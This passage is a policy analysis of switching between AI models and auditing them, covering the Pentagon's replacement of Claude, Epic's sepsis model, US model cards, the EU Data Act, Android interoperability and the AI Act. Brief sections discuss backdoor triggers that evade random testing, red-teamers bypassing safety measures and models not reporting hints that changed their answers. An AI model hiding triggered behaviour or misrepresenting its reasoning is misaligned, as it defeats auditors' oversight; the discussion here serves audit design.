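Kahn was particularly concerned about staff habits. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check, and she expected them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows, would be most at risk. No export format can transfer users' sense of a model's weaknesses, though a written record of each model's known errors might help.

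The technical work also took effort. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reports that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude. Even so, Maven was among the first systems to finish. One reason may be that Palantir's software now lets developers who build on it choose among models, although Maven's importance must also have given it priority. If the software did help, compatibility made a difference here without a mandate. But Maven's users can choose only among the models that Palantir supports. A hospital whose record-system vendor supports a single AI model would gain little from a rule that applied only to the companies that make the models.

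Michael similarly said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model. A second approved model would have provided an alternative and avoided much of the delay from testing and approval. But maintaining a backup takes substantial staff time. On the earlier figures, doctors at the hospital would need about 185 hours to check 2,200 summaries from a backup model, and they would have to repeat much of this whenever the backup changed. A common request format would reduce only the work of keeping the second model connected.

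### Easy switching and a provider's safety limits

Making it easier for customers to leave an unsafe model also makes it easier for them to leave a provider whose safety limits they dislike. As in the example of the hospital with an unsafe model, a buyer that would gain 3 from a use its provider forbids accepts the limit if the switching cost is 4, but moves to a provider that allows the use if the cost is 2. A provider that expects this may drop the limit to keep the customer.

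Hegseth used this kind of leverage at a meeting on 24 February, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns. Switching also removed the two disputed limits immediately, because they were terms of Anthropic's contract. Any remaining limits depend on the new suppliers' terms, how their models behave and the law.

The pressure was weaker than Hegseth suggested, because at least one of the alternatives had similar limits. OpenAI said publicly that it shared Anthropic's red lines. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for full flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and inside the company. A buyer gains less by leaving if the other providers set the same limits. Easy switching also lets customers who want stricter limits reward the providers that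 set them.

Anthropic's losses are a poor measure of this pressure, because the government went much further than changing suppliers and tried to stop every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic at all. The company estimated that the measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor but could not punish one for criticising it. An interoperability rule would make it easier for the Pentagon to change vendors but has no bearing on whether it can punish them.

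Lock-in would not have protected Anthropic's limits very well. At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. A government that cannot leave a provider may try to compel it instead. Most customers have no such power, so lock-in may do more to protect a provider's limits against them, though it also protects bad terms.

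The June order raises a related concern. If customers can switch to another model within the hour, suspending one does less damage, so officials may be willing to do it on weaker evidence. That helps when the model is dangerous, but it leaves the provider with less protection when the government's motive is doubtful, because fewer customers will have a reason to object.

A limit written into law would bind every supplier, so no buyer could avoid it by switching. Michael said the law already prohibited both disputed uses. Anthropic answered, at least on surveillance, that the law had not kept up with what AI can do.

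## What independent auditors need and whether mandates have supplied it

In both 2026 withdrawals, the government decided that users should stop, for reasons that had little to do with measured errors. A hospital that wants to leave an AI model because it invents drug doses first needs somebody to find those doses, and what that person can find depends largely on what they can examine. An export rule or an open API would provide some of the material they need, but not the material that companies guard most closely.

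### Four levels of access

Researchers usually sort access into "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box", but they disagree on what "grey-box" means. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a working system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for a limited view of the model's internal activity. A provider might grant one and refuse the other, so the table uses plainer descriptions.

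| What the auditor has | Questions it can answer | Would data export or an open API provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often does the model fail on a given set of cases? | Yes, an API is enough if its terms allow testing |
| Logs and version history | What happened to this patient? Did the model's behaviour change in May? | Export could provide the deployer's logs, but not the provider's |
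| Documentation of training and testing | Has anyone tested the model for this use, and on which patients? | No |
| Internal access to the model | Does it have hidden faults? What could it do without its safeguards? | No, unless the weights are open |

An auditor can answer most of a hospital's questions from a model's outputs alone, for example by sending a few thousand old discharge notes through the API and counting the medicines that the model drops. But outputs are a poor way to find faults that appear only in unusual conditions. *Expanding External Access* points out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the results depend on how the evaluator chooses them. It adds that such tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in the model. Suppose a phrase that occurs in one discharge note out of 100,000 makes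 the model double a dose. An auditor who tests 3,000 notes at random has about a 3% chance of including one with the phrase.

If a patient goes home with ten times the right dose, an investigator needs the notes the software sent to the model, the prompt in force that day, the model version, the summary the model returned and any change the doctor made. An overall error rate would not explain what happened. The hospital, as deployer, can keep all of these records. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only inputs, outputs and externally visible behaviour. An export rule that covered logs could give the regulator almost the same evidence as the hospital. It would not cover the provider's own records, such as which safety filter altered an answer.

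Documentation can answer questions that querying the model cannot, such as whether anyone has tried it on notes from a children's ward. Brundage and colleagues class documentation, source code and training data as "outside-the-box" access, separate from access to the model's internals. But the provider writes the documentation, so an auditor who has only documents can check whether they are consistent, but needs some way to test the model to check whether they are true.

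A provider can also let evaluators change the model. They might train it further on their own data, switch off its safety filters, or query a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests. This matters most for misuse risks, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to. A hospital that wants accurate summaries rarely needs such access, though it benefits if someone else has had it. Open weights give everyone much of this access, but not the training data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are becoming more restrictive about their data and designs as competition increases, which leaves outsiders more dependent on studying the models' outputs.

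### How Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a hospital algorithm, Epic's sepsis model, needed only the model's outputs and the hospital's own records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The model, built into Epic's record software, repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the score was high. Many hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about its accuracy.

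In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They used clinical data and diagnosis codes to decide which patients had developed sepsis, then checked whether the model had given those patients higher scores beforehand.

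They summarised accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. The next table shows how the model performed there at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range.

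| | Developed sepsis | Did not develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. An alert could have helped most when doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, but the model flagged such patients in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the alert threshold would have reduced missed cases but increased false alerts, or the reverse. It would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The choice of definition is a better reason for caution, because doctors define sepsis in several ways and a model trained on one definition will look worse when researchers test it against another.

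The Michigan result also came from only one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside results for the original model ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model was as accurate as Epic advertised at some hospitals and worse than chance in at least one. A single national figure would have misled many buyers even if it had been an accurate average.

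Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used one fixed formula everywhere, whereas the second is trained on local data and uses a newer international definition of sepsis. These changes address two likely causes of the poor results. The timing suggests that outside criticism influenced Epic, although the company may have planned a new version anyway.

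Later evaluators found the second version better but still flawed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four large health systems and reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, with wide variation between institutions and many false alerts. A model with a good AUC can still produce many false alerts when a condition is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 40 of them and 15% of the rest, it produces about 143 false alerts, and only 22% of its alerts are correct.

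The Michigan audit did not depend on an interoperability mandate. The researchers collected their data before the information-blocking rules took effect. They needed the model's scores and a reliable record of what happened to each patient, and they worked for the institution that held both. They did not need to inspect the model itself, and even its complete formula would not have let anyone estimate its accuracy without patient records. Similarly, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments, and two of the six researchers worked for a public health system in Houston.

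Many hospitals have such data but don't use it. According to the multicentre study, health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. A right of access would change little at a hospital with no statistician to analyse the data.

Discharge summaries are harder to audit than sepsis alerts. Sepsis shows up in laboratory results and treatment records, so software can count the cases. When an AI model drops a medicine from a summary, somebody usually has to read the notes to notice. A doctor who spent five minutes on each summary would need about 3,200 hours to check as many summaries as Michigan had hospital stays. The easiest substitute for this review is a record of the corrections that the hospital's doctors already make.

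A Medicare pilot illustrates how useful records of corrections can be. Six companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). They show how often review changed the result, without any access to the AI itself, though not that patients would otherwise have lost treatment, since people reviewed these cases.

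### AI model cards, required and then dropped

The United States also tried to supply documentation, through a final rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024). Since January 2025, certified record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. The set, often called an AI model card, covers who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

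The rule had a wide reach because certified developers served more than 96% of hospitals. Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The rule might have covered the hypothetical hospital's summary button if the record vendor supplied the AI and a summary counted as support for a clinical decision.

A model card provides much less than an audit. The developer wrote the card and could mark outside validation results as unavailable if it had none. That is useful for a buyer to know, but it doesn't cause anyone to validate the tool. Michigan's researchers already had Epic's accuracy figures. A card would have listed such figures for every tool, along with a description of its training data, but it could not have shown that Epic's figures overstated the tool's accuracy at Michigan.

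In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024), ONC urged clinicians to tell their leaders and vendors to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, under a new administration, it proposed to abolish the source attribute requirement. ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, and no evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. ONC had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now said the expected benefits were not appearing.

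This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the requirement was less than a year old and ONC cited no study that had looked for such use. A hospital committee that read a card and decided not to buy the tool would normally leave no public record of it. But the requirement's supporters had little evidence of benefit either, since the $3 billion was only a forecast. Nobody seems to have measured whether the cards changed any hospital's decisions.

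ONC also relied on vendors' complaints that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information, and that the rule applied to certified developers but not to other technology companies with similar products. The second complaint was fair, as ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar technologies alike. That unfairness could equally have justified a broader rule, but Congress would probably have had to write it.

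ONC also linked the removal of the model cards to a January 2025 executive order that told agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's order on AI. But ONC notes in its removal proposal that it had first proposed the model cards more than six months before that earlier order was issued.

A large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the card's main readers had always been the hospital teams that govern, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label and argued that information about the training data can reveal whether a tool is likely to give biased or incorrect results.

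ONC adopted the removal in its final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026, effective 28 December. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC accepted that transparency has value but reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal nondiscrimination rule. The first reason does not address the commenters who had purchasing and safety teams in mind. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. Pennic reports that the final rule also ended the duty to manage risks, including federal checks on how developers monitor a tool for declining accuracy.

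Hospitals can still require the 31 attributes in their contracts, and vendors that have already prepared the cards may keep supplying them. A large health system can probably insist on that requirement, but a small practice will find it harder.

### Testing foundation models from outside

Most foundation-model providers have never been subject to certification, so auditors' access to their models depends mainly on contracts and goodwill. Brundage and colleagues find that outsiders can often use leading models only through an ordinary API, and that their access depends on the developer's discretion. A provider can therefore choose a lenient evaluator or end an arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

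An API is of limited use to an auditor if the provider's terms forbid the test. OpenAI's terms of use have barred users from bypassing its safety measures, but an auditor has to try to bypass them to find out whether they work. Goyal and colleagues cite 2026 research on extracting books from commercial language models. A provider may regard such work as an attack on its product, but an outsider would use the same methods to discover that a model had memorised copyrighted books or, more worryingly for a hospital, patients' notes.

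Testing a model can lead to a suspended account as well as a lawsuit. If a hospital tests its AI model with requests for lethal doses, the provider's automated systems may suspend the account the hospital also uses to write discharge summaries. The hospital could test from a separate account, but the provider might still link the two.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues added standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending each report to every company the flaw might affect, which is useful because an attack that works on one model often works on others. These proposals would make testing safer for researchers,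 but they would not give anyone access to logs, documents or model internals.

A promise from the provider is weaker than a law, since the provider judges what counts as good faith and can change its policy. In American health care, the Cures Act made it a condition of certification that vendors not restrict people from discussing a product's usability, security or interoperability, or their own experience of using it, as some contracts had done. A hospital that publishes a bad result therefore has some legal protection. Nobody appears to have measured how many more problems this protection has exposed, but it places little burden on vendors and requires no access to their code. Legislators could apply the same rule to AI providers.

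Audits also go out of date when a model changes. Even if the hospital requests an exact version, the service behind that version name can change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how software faults degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One fault initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting.

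An outside auditor would have done little better at the start. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a test of thirty requests had a 21% chance of including a misrouted one, and a misrouted request didn't always produce a noticeably worse answer. When the rate reached 16%, the chance rose to over 99%, but the auditor would have had to run the test while the rate was that high. A hospital that sends the same set of notes every day has a reasonable chance of catching a large change but will usually miss a small one. Only the provider's records can show which server handled a request. A mandate could require providers to attach that information and the exact model version to each answer, and to notify customers when they discover a fault. Neither an export of the hospital's data nor a common API would show which server handled a request.

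The logs can also lack readable reasoning, because several providers encrypt it. If a summary of clinical notes contains an invented dose, an auditor might be able to tell from the reasoning whether the model misread the notes or guessed. When OpenAI first hid its models' reasoning in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason, and rivals can indeed use reasoning text to train cheaper imitations.

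Readable reasoning would be useful evidence for auditors, but not a reliable explanation of a model's answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to questions and measured how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but auditors have no reason to assume that newer ones report their reasoning fully. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which limits what auditors can learn from even a complete, readable log.

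For everyday oversight, a hospital is better served by records of the model's inputs, its outputs and what the doctor changed. The hospital can keep these records itself if its electronic health record vendor's software allows, and they don't depend on a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

### The providers' objections and supervised access

Providers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and each additional person with access gives attackers another account to steal. Details of training methods are valuable to competitors, and an auditor may later work for one. Logs contain other customers' confidential material, including medical notes. Anthropic reported that privacy controls prevented its own engineers from examining some of the conversations they needed to trace the 2025 faults.

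These objections apply unevenly to the four levels. The output tests a hospital needs expose nothing a paying customer couldn't obtain, although very many queries could help someone imitate the model. Giving a hospital its own logs reveals no other customer's data. Documentation can leave out trade secrets, and the 31 source attributes called for descriptions of a tool, not its code. The security objection is strongest for internal access.

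Supervised access is the most promising way to let auditors examine a model's internals without exposing its weights to theft. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model without copying its weights. An auditor might write a program that measures the model's internal activity while it summarises a thousand notes. The provider runs the program in a sealed environment and returns the measurements, and can also limit how much data leaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so an auditor limited to ten megabytes a day would need about 550 years to copy it. Compression would shorten this, but not enough to make theft practical.

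Such limits on file size protect the weights better than they protect other secrets, because an auditor can learn a valuable training method from a single page. To protect those secrets, providers would have to rely on confidentiality agreements and on rules about whom the auditor may work for next. Confidentiality then raises the question of how much the public may learn, since a hospital choosing between two models gains little from a review it cannot read. Goyal and colleagues cite a Reuters report from October 2026 about a fight over what independent reviews of AI companies should make public.

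Patient privacy is easier to protect if auditors examine records where they are already held. Michigan's researchers studied their own hospital's records, without having to send them to Epic or anyone else. Several hospitals could each check their own AI summaries in the same way and share only the counts. If 20 hospitals each checked 1,200 summaries, the total would be 24,000, slightly more than the 23,500 needed from each model to detect a rise in invented doses from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The hospitals would have to use the same model version and similar prompts, and agree on what counts as an error.

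Another weakness of supervised access is that the provider controls the computers and could give the auditor a more careful version of the model than customers get, either deliberately or through a configuration error. Health record software in Oklahoma passed certification with data sharing switched on but reached customers with it switched off. An auditor can check for such differences by sending the same questions through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the auditor must ask each question many times and repeat the whole comparison after each update.

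## Laws and proposals that reach foundation models

A legal text sets out what a company must do, who can enforce the duty and when it starts, but not what happens afterwards. Congress banned information blocking in the Cures Act of 2016, and nearly ten years later the government had not fined anyone. Most measures that affect foundation models are newer or have not become law, so there is little evidence yet of what they achieve. Much of the commentary on them comes from law firms that advise cloud providers or their customers, and the firms disagree about what some of the texts cover.

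### Leaving a cloud service under the Data Act

The European Union's Data Act is the closest thing to a switching law for AI models, although it was written with cloud computing in mind. Its Chapter VI has applied since 12 September 2025, with no grace period for older contracts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It protects customers in the EU wherever the provider is based, so a European hospital could use it against an American AI company.

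DLA Piper's *Cloud exit under the EU Data Act* (2026) sets out the timetable for leaving a cloud provider. A contract can require at most two months' notice from the customer. A transition of up to 30 days follows, during which the provider must keep the service running, help with the move and warn of known risks to continuity. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. A provider that cannot technically finish the transition in 30 days must explain why within 14 working days, and may then take up to seven months.

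A hospital that gave notice on 1 March 2027 would normally complete the switch by 31 May and could retrieve data until at least 30 June. If the provider needed the full seven months, the switch could last until 1 December. The normal timetable leaves about 13 weeks, and one doctor would need about nine of them for retesting.

The two-month limit applies only to the notice a customer gives, so Anthropic can still retire a model with 60 days' notice. The duty to keep the service running might oblige a provider to maintain an old model until a customer has finished leaving, but that reading is untested. If a model invents drug doses, the hospital can stop sending it requests the same day. The notice period affects only how long the hospital pays.

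Taylor Wessing reads the right to export data as covering inputs, outputs and metadata, including settings and logs. For the hospital, this would mean its stored prompts and summaries and probably the record of which model version wrote each summary. The contract must list every category of exportable data and every exclusion for trade secrets, so the hospital can check the list before it signs. It is less clear whether the right covers encrypted reasoning. The hospital's own requests generated it, but a provider would probably call it a trade secret, and regulators have given little guidance.

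Providers of platforms and software must also offer open interfaces free of charge. In Taylor Wessing's view, however, only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, must ensure that what a customer moves still works after the switch.

After a successful switch, the provider must delete the customer's data. This protects patients' privacy but can destroy evidence. A hospital that switched because the model invented drug doses would have to retrieve its logs before leaving, since the provider might no longer have them when an investigator asked.

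### What leaving costs

Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge a departing customer only the direct costs of the switch. From that date, it may not charge for switching at all, including for moving the data out. The ban matters most to companies with huge archives. If the hospital had 100,000 notes and summaries of 20 kilobytes each, it would have two gigabytes to move, and the ban would save it 20 cents at an illustrative price of 10 cents per gigabyte.

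Early termination fees could cost far more. The Act lets providers agree fixed terms with "proportionate" penalties for leaving early, but doesn't define "proportionate". Taylor Wessing reports that some providers demand everything due for the rest of the term. If the hospital signed for three years at €10,000 a month and left after one year, such a provider would demand €240,000. If serving the hospital would have cost the provider €6,000 a month, a penalty covering only its lost profit would be €96,000. Either sum could keep a hospital with a mediocre model for another two years. Customers avoid this problem if they pay for what they use instead of accepting a discount in return for a long commitment.

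According to the trade site A-Team Insight, providers may also keep charging customers what it costs to move data between services they use in parallel. A hospital that tests a second model on the same notes could therefore pay for the transfer, though for text the amount would again be tiny.

Taylor Wessing saw no immediate sign that national regulators were preparing to enforce the switching rules, and found that many customers hardly knew about them.

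### Whether a model API counts as a cloud service

These rights apply only to a "data processing service". The Act defines this as a digital service that gives customers on-demand access to a shared pool of configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources, which they can obtain and release with little effort.

In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, Gauci argues that a metered model API fits the definition. A business customer sets itself up, pays for each token and can increase its use without negotiating, so in substance it is buying computing. Platforms that offer models within a larger cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, fit even more clearly, because that cloud already falls under the Act.

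Consumer chat products probably fall outside the definition. The European Commission's guidance of January 2026 gives music streaming as an example of a service outside it, because the customer pays for music and not for configurable computing. Similarly, a chatbot customer who asks for a recipe is paying for an answer. Business versions are harder to classify, since their administrators can set retention rules, assign roles and deploy fine-tuned models.

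Gauci's argument about APIs is plausible, but a court could reject it. A hospital that sends a discharge note through an API also wants an answer, and it can change only a few settings of the system that produces the answer. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, it is unclear whether "AI as a Service" falls within the definition. The Commission's guidance does not bind the courts, and Gauci expects the outcome to depend on how broadly the EU's Court of Justice interprets "configurable" and "elastic".

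The answer is even less certain if the hospital buys its AI through the maker of its record system. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a dispute over whether to classify a service by its underlying infrastructure or by what the customer receives. A summary button that runs on Bedrock probably falls under the Act if it is classified by infrastructure, but it looks more like music streaming if it is classified by what the hospital receives, which is finished summaries. Gauci makes the same comparison for a legal assistant that only drafts documents.

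Even if the Act covers APIs, Gauci finds that it gives no access to a model's weights, training data or "outputs as such". Excluding outputs seems to conflict with a right to export output data. The most likely reading is that the hospital can retrieve the summaries a provider has stored for it, but has no broader right to the model's outputs.

A fine-tuned model is a borderline case for export. The law firm Taylor Wessing counts derived data created during the service as exportable, so a hospital might claim the adjustments a provider made to a model using the hospital's examples. Even if the claim succeeded, the hospital could not use those adjustments without the base model.

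The Act also requires providers to protect non-personal data in the EU from unlawful access by foreign governments. It does not stop a foreign government from cutting off access to the model itself, as the United States did in June 2026.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that its changes to data law, including the Data Act, are still under negotiation. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. Talks on a final text cannot start before then, so the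 ban on switching charges should take effect as planned in January 2027.

The Council's compromise text, as Greenberg Traurig describes it, would make two exceptions for contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. One would cover services that a provider has largely adapted to a particular customer, and the other would cover small and medium-sized providers. Neither would apply to basic infrastructure, and the limits on switching charges would remain. Taylor Wessing attributes the first exception to the expense that renegotiating custom contracts can involve.

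These exceptions would rarely affect foundation models, because the largest providers are too big for the second one and AI contracts from before September 2025 are becoming rare. A hospital with an older, customised record system is more likely to lose rights, and its AI summaries might depend on that system.

The text would also state expressly that providers may charge proportionate early termination penalties, without defining "proportionate". It would give BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, a role in coordinating enforcement, which might help because telecoms regulators have long experience of making companies release customers on time.

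The Council left the definition of a data processing service unchanged, so the Omnibus would not settle whether model APIs count as one. Lawmakers could still exclude all platform and software services from the switching duties, as the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) asked them to do in February 2026. Most model APIs would then probably fall outside those duties, whatever the courts decided about "elastic".

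### Google's Android and rival assistants

The EU's other main interoperability law, the Digital Markets Act, regulates gatekeepers, the very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission used it to specify how Google must open its Android phone system to rival AI assistants. Google already had a general duty to let competitors use the same Android functions as its own services, but according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many important functions were available almost exclusively to Google's Gemini.

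| What an assistant needs | Functions open to any assistant | Functions for which Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| To start when the user wants it | Long press on the home button; wake word | None |
| To know the context | Live data from the microphone, camera and screen | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing |
| To act | None | Carrying out tasks through apps' own commands; operating apps through the screen; changing system settings |
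| To run well | Google's built-in models; the rival's own models on the phone; running in the background | None |

The Commission counts 11 functions in the final measures. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12, listing proactive suggestions as the only one dropped from the 13 in the April draft. The two counts seem to differ mostly because of how functions are classified. The Commission's description of the final measures still includes proactive suggestions, under context-aware intelligence, and it puts access to Gmail and other Google apps under the function for carrying out tasks in apps.

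Google must provide all this free of charge, in the next major version of Android and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Users must be able to consent to each kind of access.

For the five restricted functions, Google may admit only assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. Each assessment may take at most four weeks. The Commission emphasises that independent third parties, as well as Google, will certify assistants. Wolters Kluwer adds that Google approves those third parties, can revoke a certification and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously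 and immediately harm users.

Some screening makes sense, because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could empty a bank account if an attacker took control of it. But Wolters Kluwer points out that the Commission, in its 2025 decision on Apple's iPhones, refused to let a gatekeeper decide which outsiders could benefit from interoperability. Certification by a competitor might also harm new entrants, though the text of the decision cannot show whether it does.

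Outsiders may find it difficult to check whether Google complies. The draft required Google to open particular APIs for several functions, but the final decision often requires only that it provide the same capability. An outside developer can check that a documented API works as described by calling it, but checking that a rival assistant performs as well as Gemini requires running both on many tasks. Google must also publish fewer progress reports than the draft proposed. A regulator requiring an AI provider to export its customers' logs could avoid some of this difficulty by specifying the fields, such as the time, the model version and the full answer.

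The decision is binding, but the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) notes that this type of proceeding does not lead to fines. To fine Google for disobeying, the Commission would have to open a separate investigation. On the same day, the Commission ordered Google to share search data with other search engines from January 2027, and made AI chatbots with search functions eligible to receive it. Sharing this data helps Google's competitors build better products, but it doesn't give deployers a way to switch models.

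Under the Android decision, a doctor with an Android phone may be able to ask Claude to find a message and add an appointment to the calendar, as Gemini already can. This decision doesn't address a deployer's freedom to change models either. The hospital's summary button runs on a provider's servers, and the decision doesn't oblige Google or anyone else to make it easier to replace. The Commission designated Android as a gatekeeper service in 2023, along with Google's search engine, app store and several other products, but not Gemini.

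The closest overlap concerns small models that run on the phone. Google must let third parties install models on the same terms as its own and share them with other apps. A company whose Android app transcribes doctors' dictation could then replace Google's built-in model with a competitor's. It would still have to test whether the new model can distinguish "fifteen milligrams" from "fifty milligrams".

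### Documentation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does more to inform customers about a model than to help them switch to another. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on them. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers may protect trade secrets, and free open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks.

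Under the Act's original timetable, this duty began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives providers 14 days to answer most requests for further information.

EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June. The main delay is to the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices. One of the delayed rules requires builders to give deployers instructions. A record vendor may therefore receive documentation from the model's provider well before it has to pass anything on to the hospital. If a discharge summary doesn't count as high-risk,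 that requirement may never apply.

Companies write these documents about their own products, as they did with the American model cards that ONC abolished. The documents could help the hospital's vendor rule out a model that cannot accept a long set of notes, and they give an auditor statements to check. The duty does not give auditors the right to test the model or examine its internals, or deployers the right to export anything.

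### Procurement rules and bills in the United States

The United States has no general law on switching AI models, but the federal government can set conditions as a customer. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, using contract terms such as data and model portability, knowledge transfer from the vendor, and clear pricing. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about October 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them.

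A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs could benefit from such terms, but a private hospital would have to negotiate its own. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, so it would not have covered the Pentagon's classified networks, where replacing Claude was hardest. Where the memorandum does apply, an agency still has to turn its general instructions into a contract that the vendor will accept. "Model portability" could mean the right to keep a copy of a fine-tuned model or only the right to take the training examples, and these two rights differ enormously in value.

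*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) points to a broader proposal in Congress, the ACCESS Act of 2025. Senator Mark Warner's bill would require portability and interoperability across large online platforms. Its supporters want people to be able to leave a social network without losing their data and contacts, but it offers little to a hospital that buys access to a model through an API. The bill had not become law when the paper was written in July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

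On 29 June 2026 Warner also released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which Pattison and colleagues consider very close to their own proposals. Those proposals would generally let anyone who may use an online service send an AI agent to use it for them. A platform could restrict the agent only to address a concrete risk, and it would have to use the least restrictive means available and disclose the restriction.

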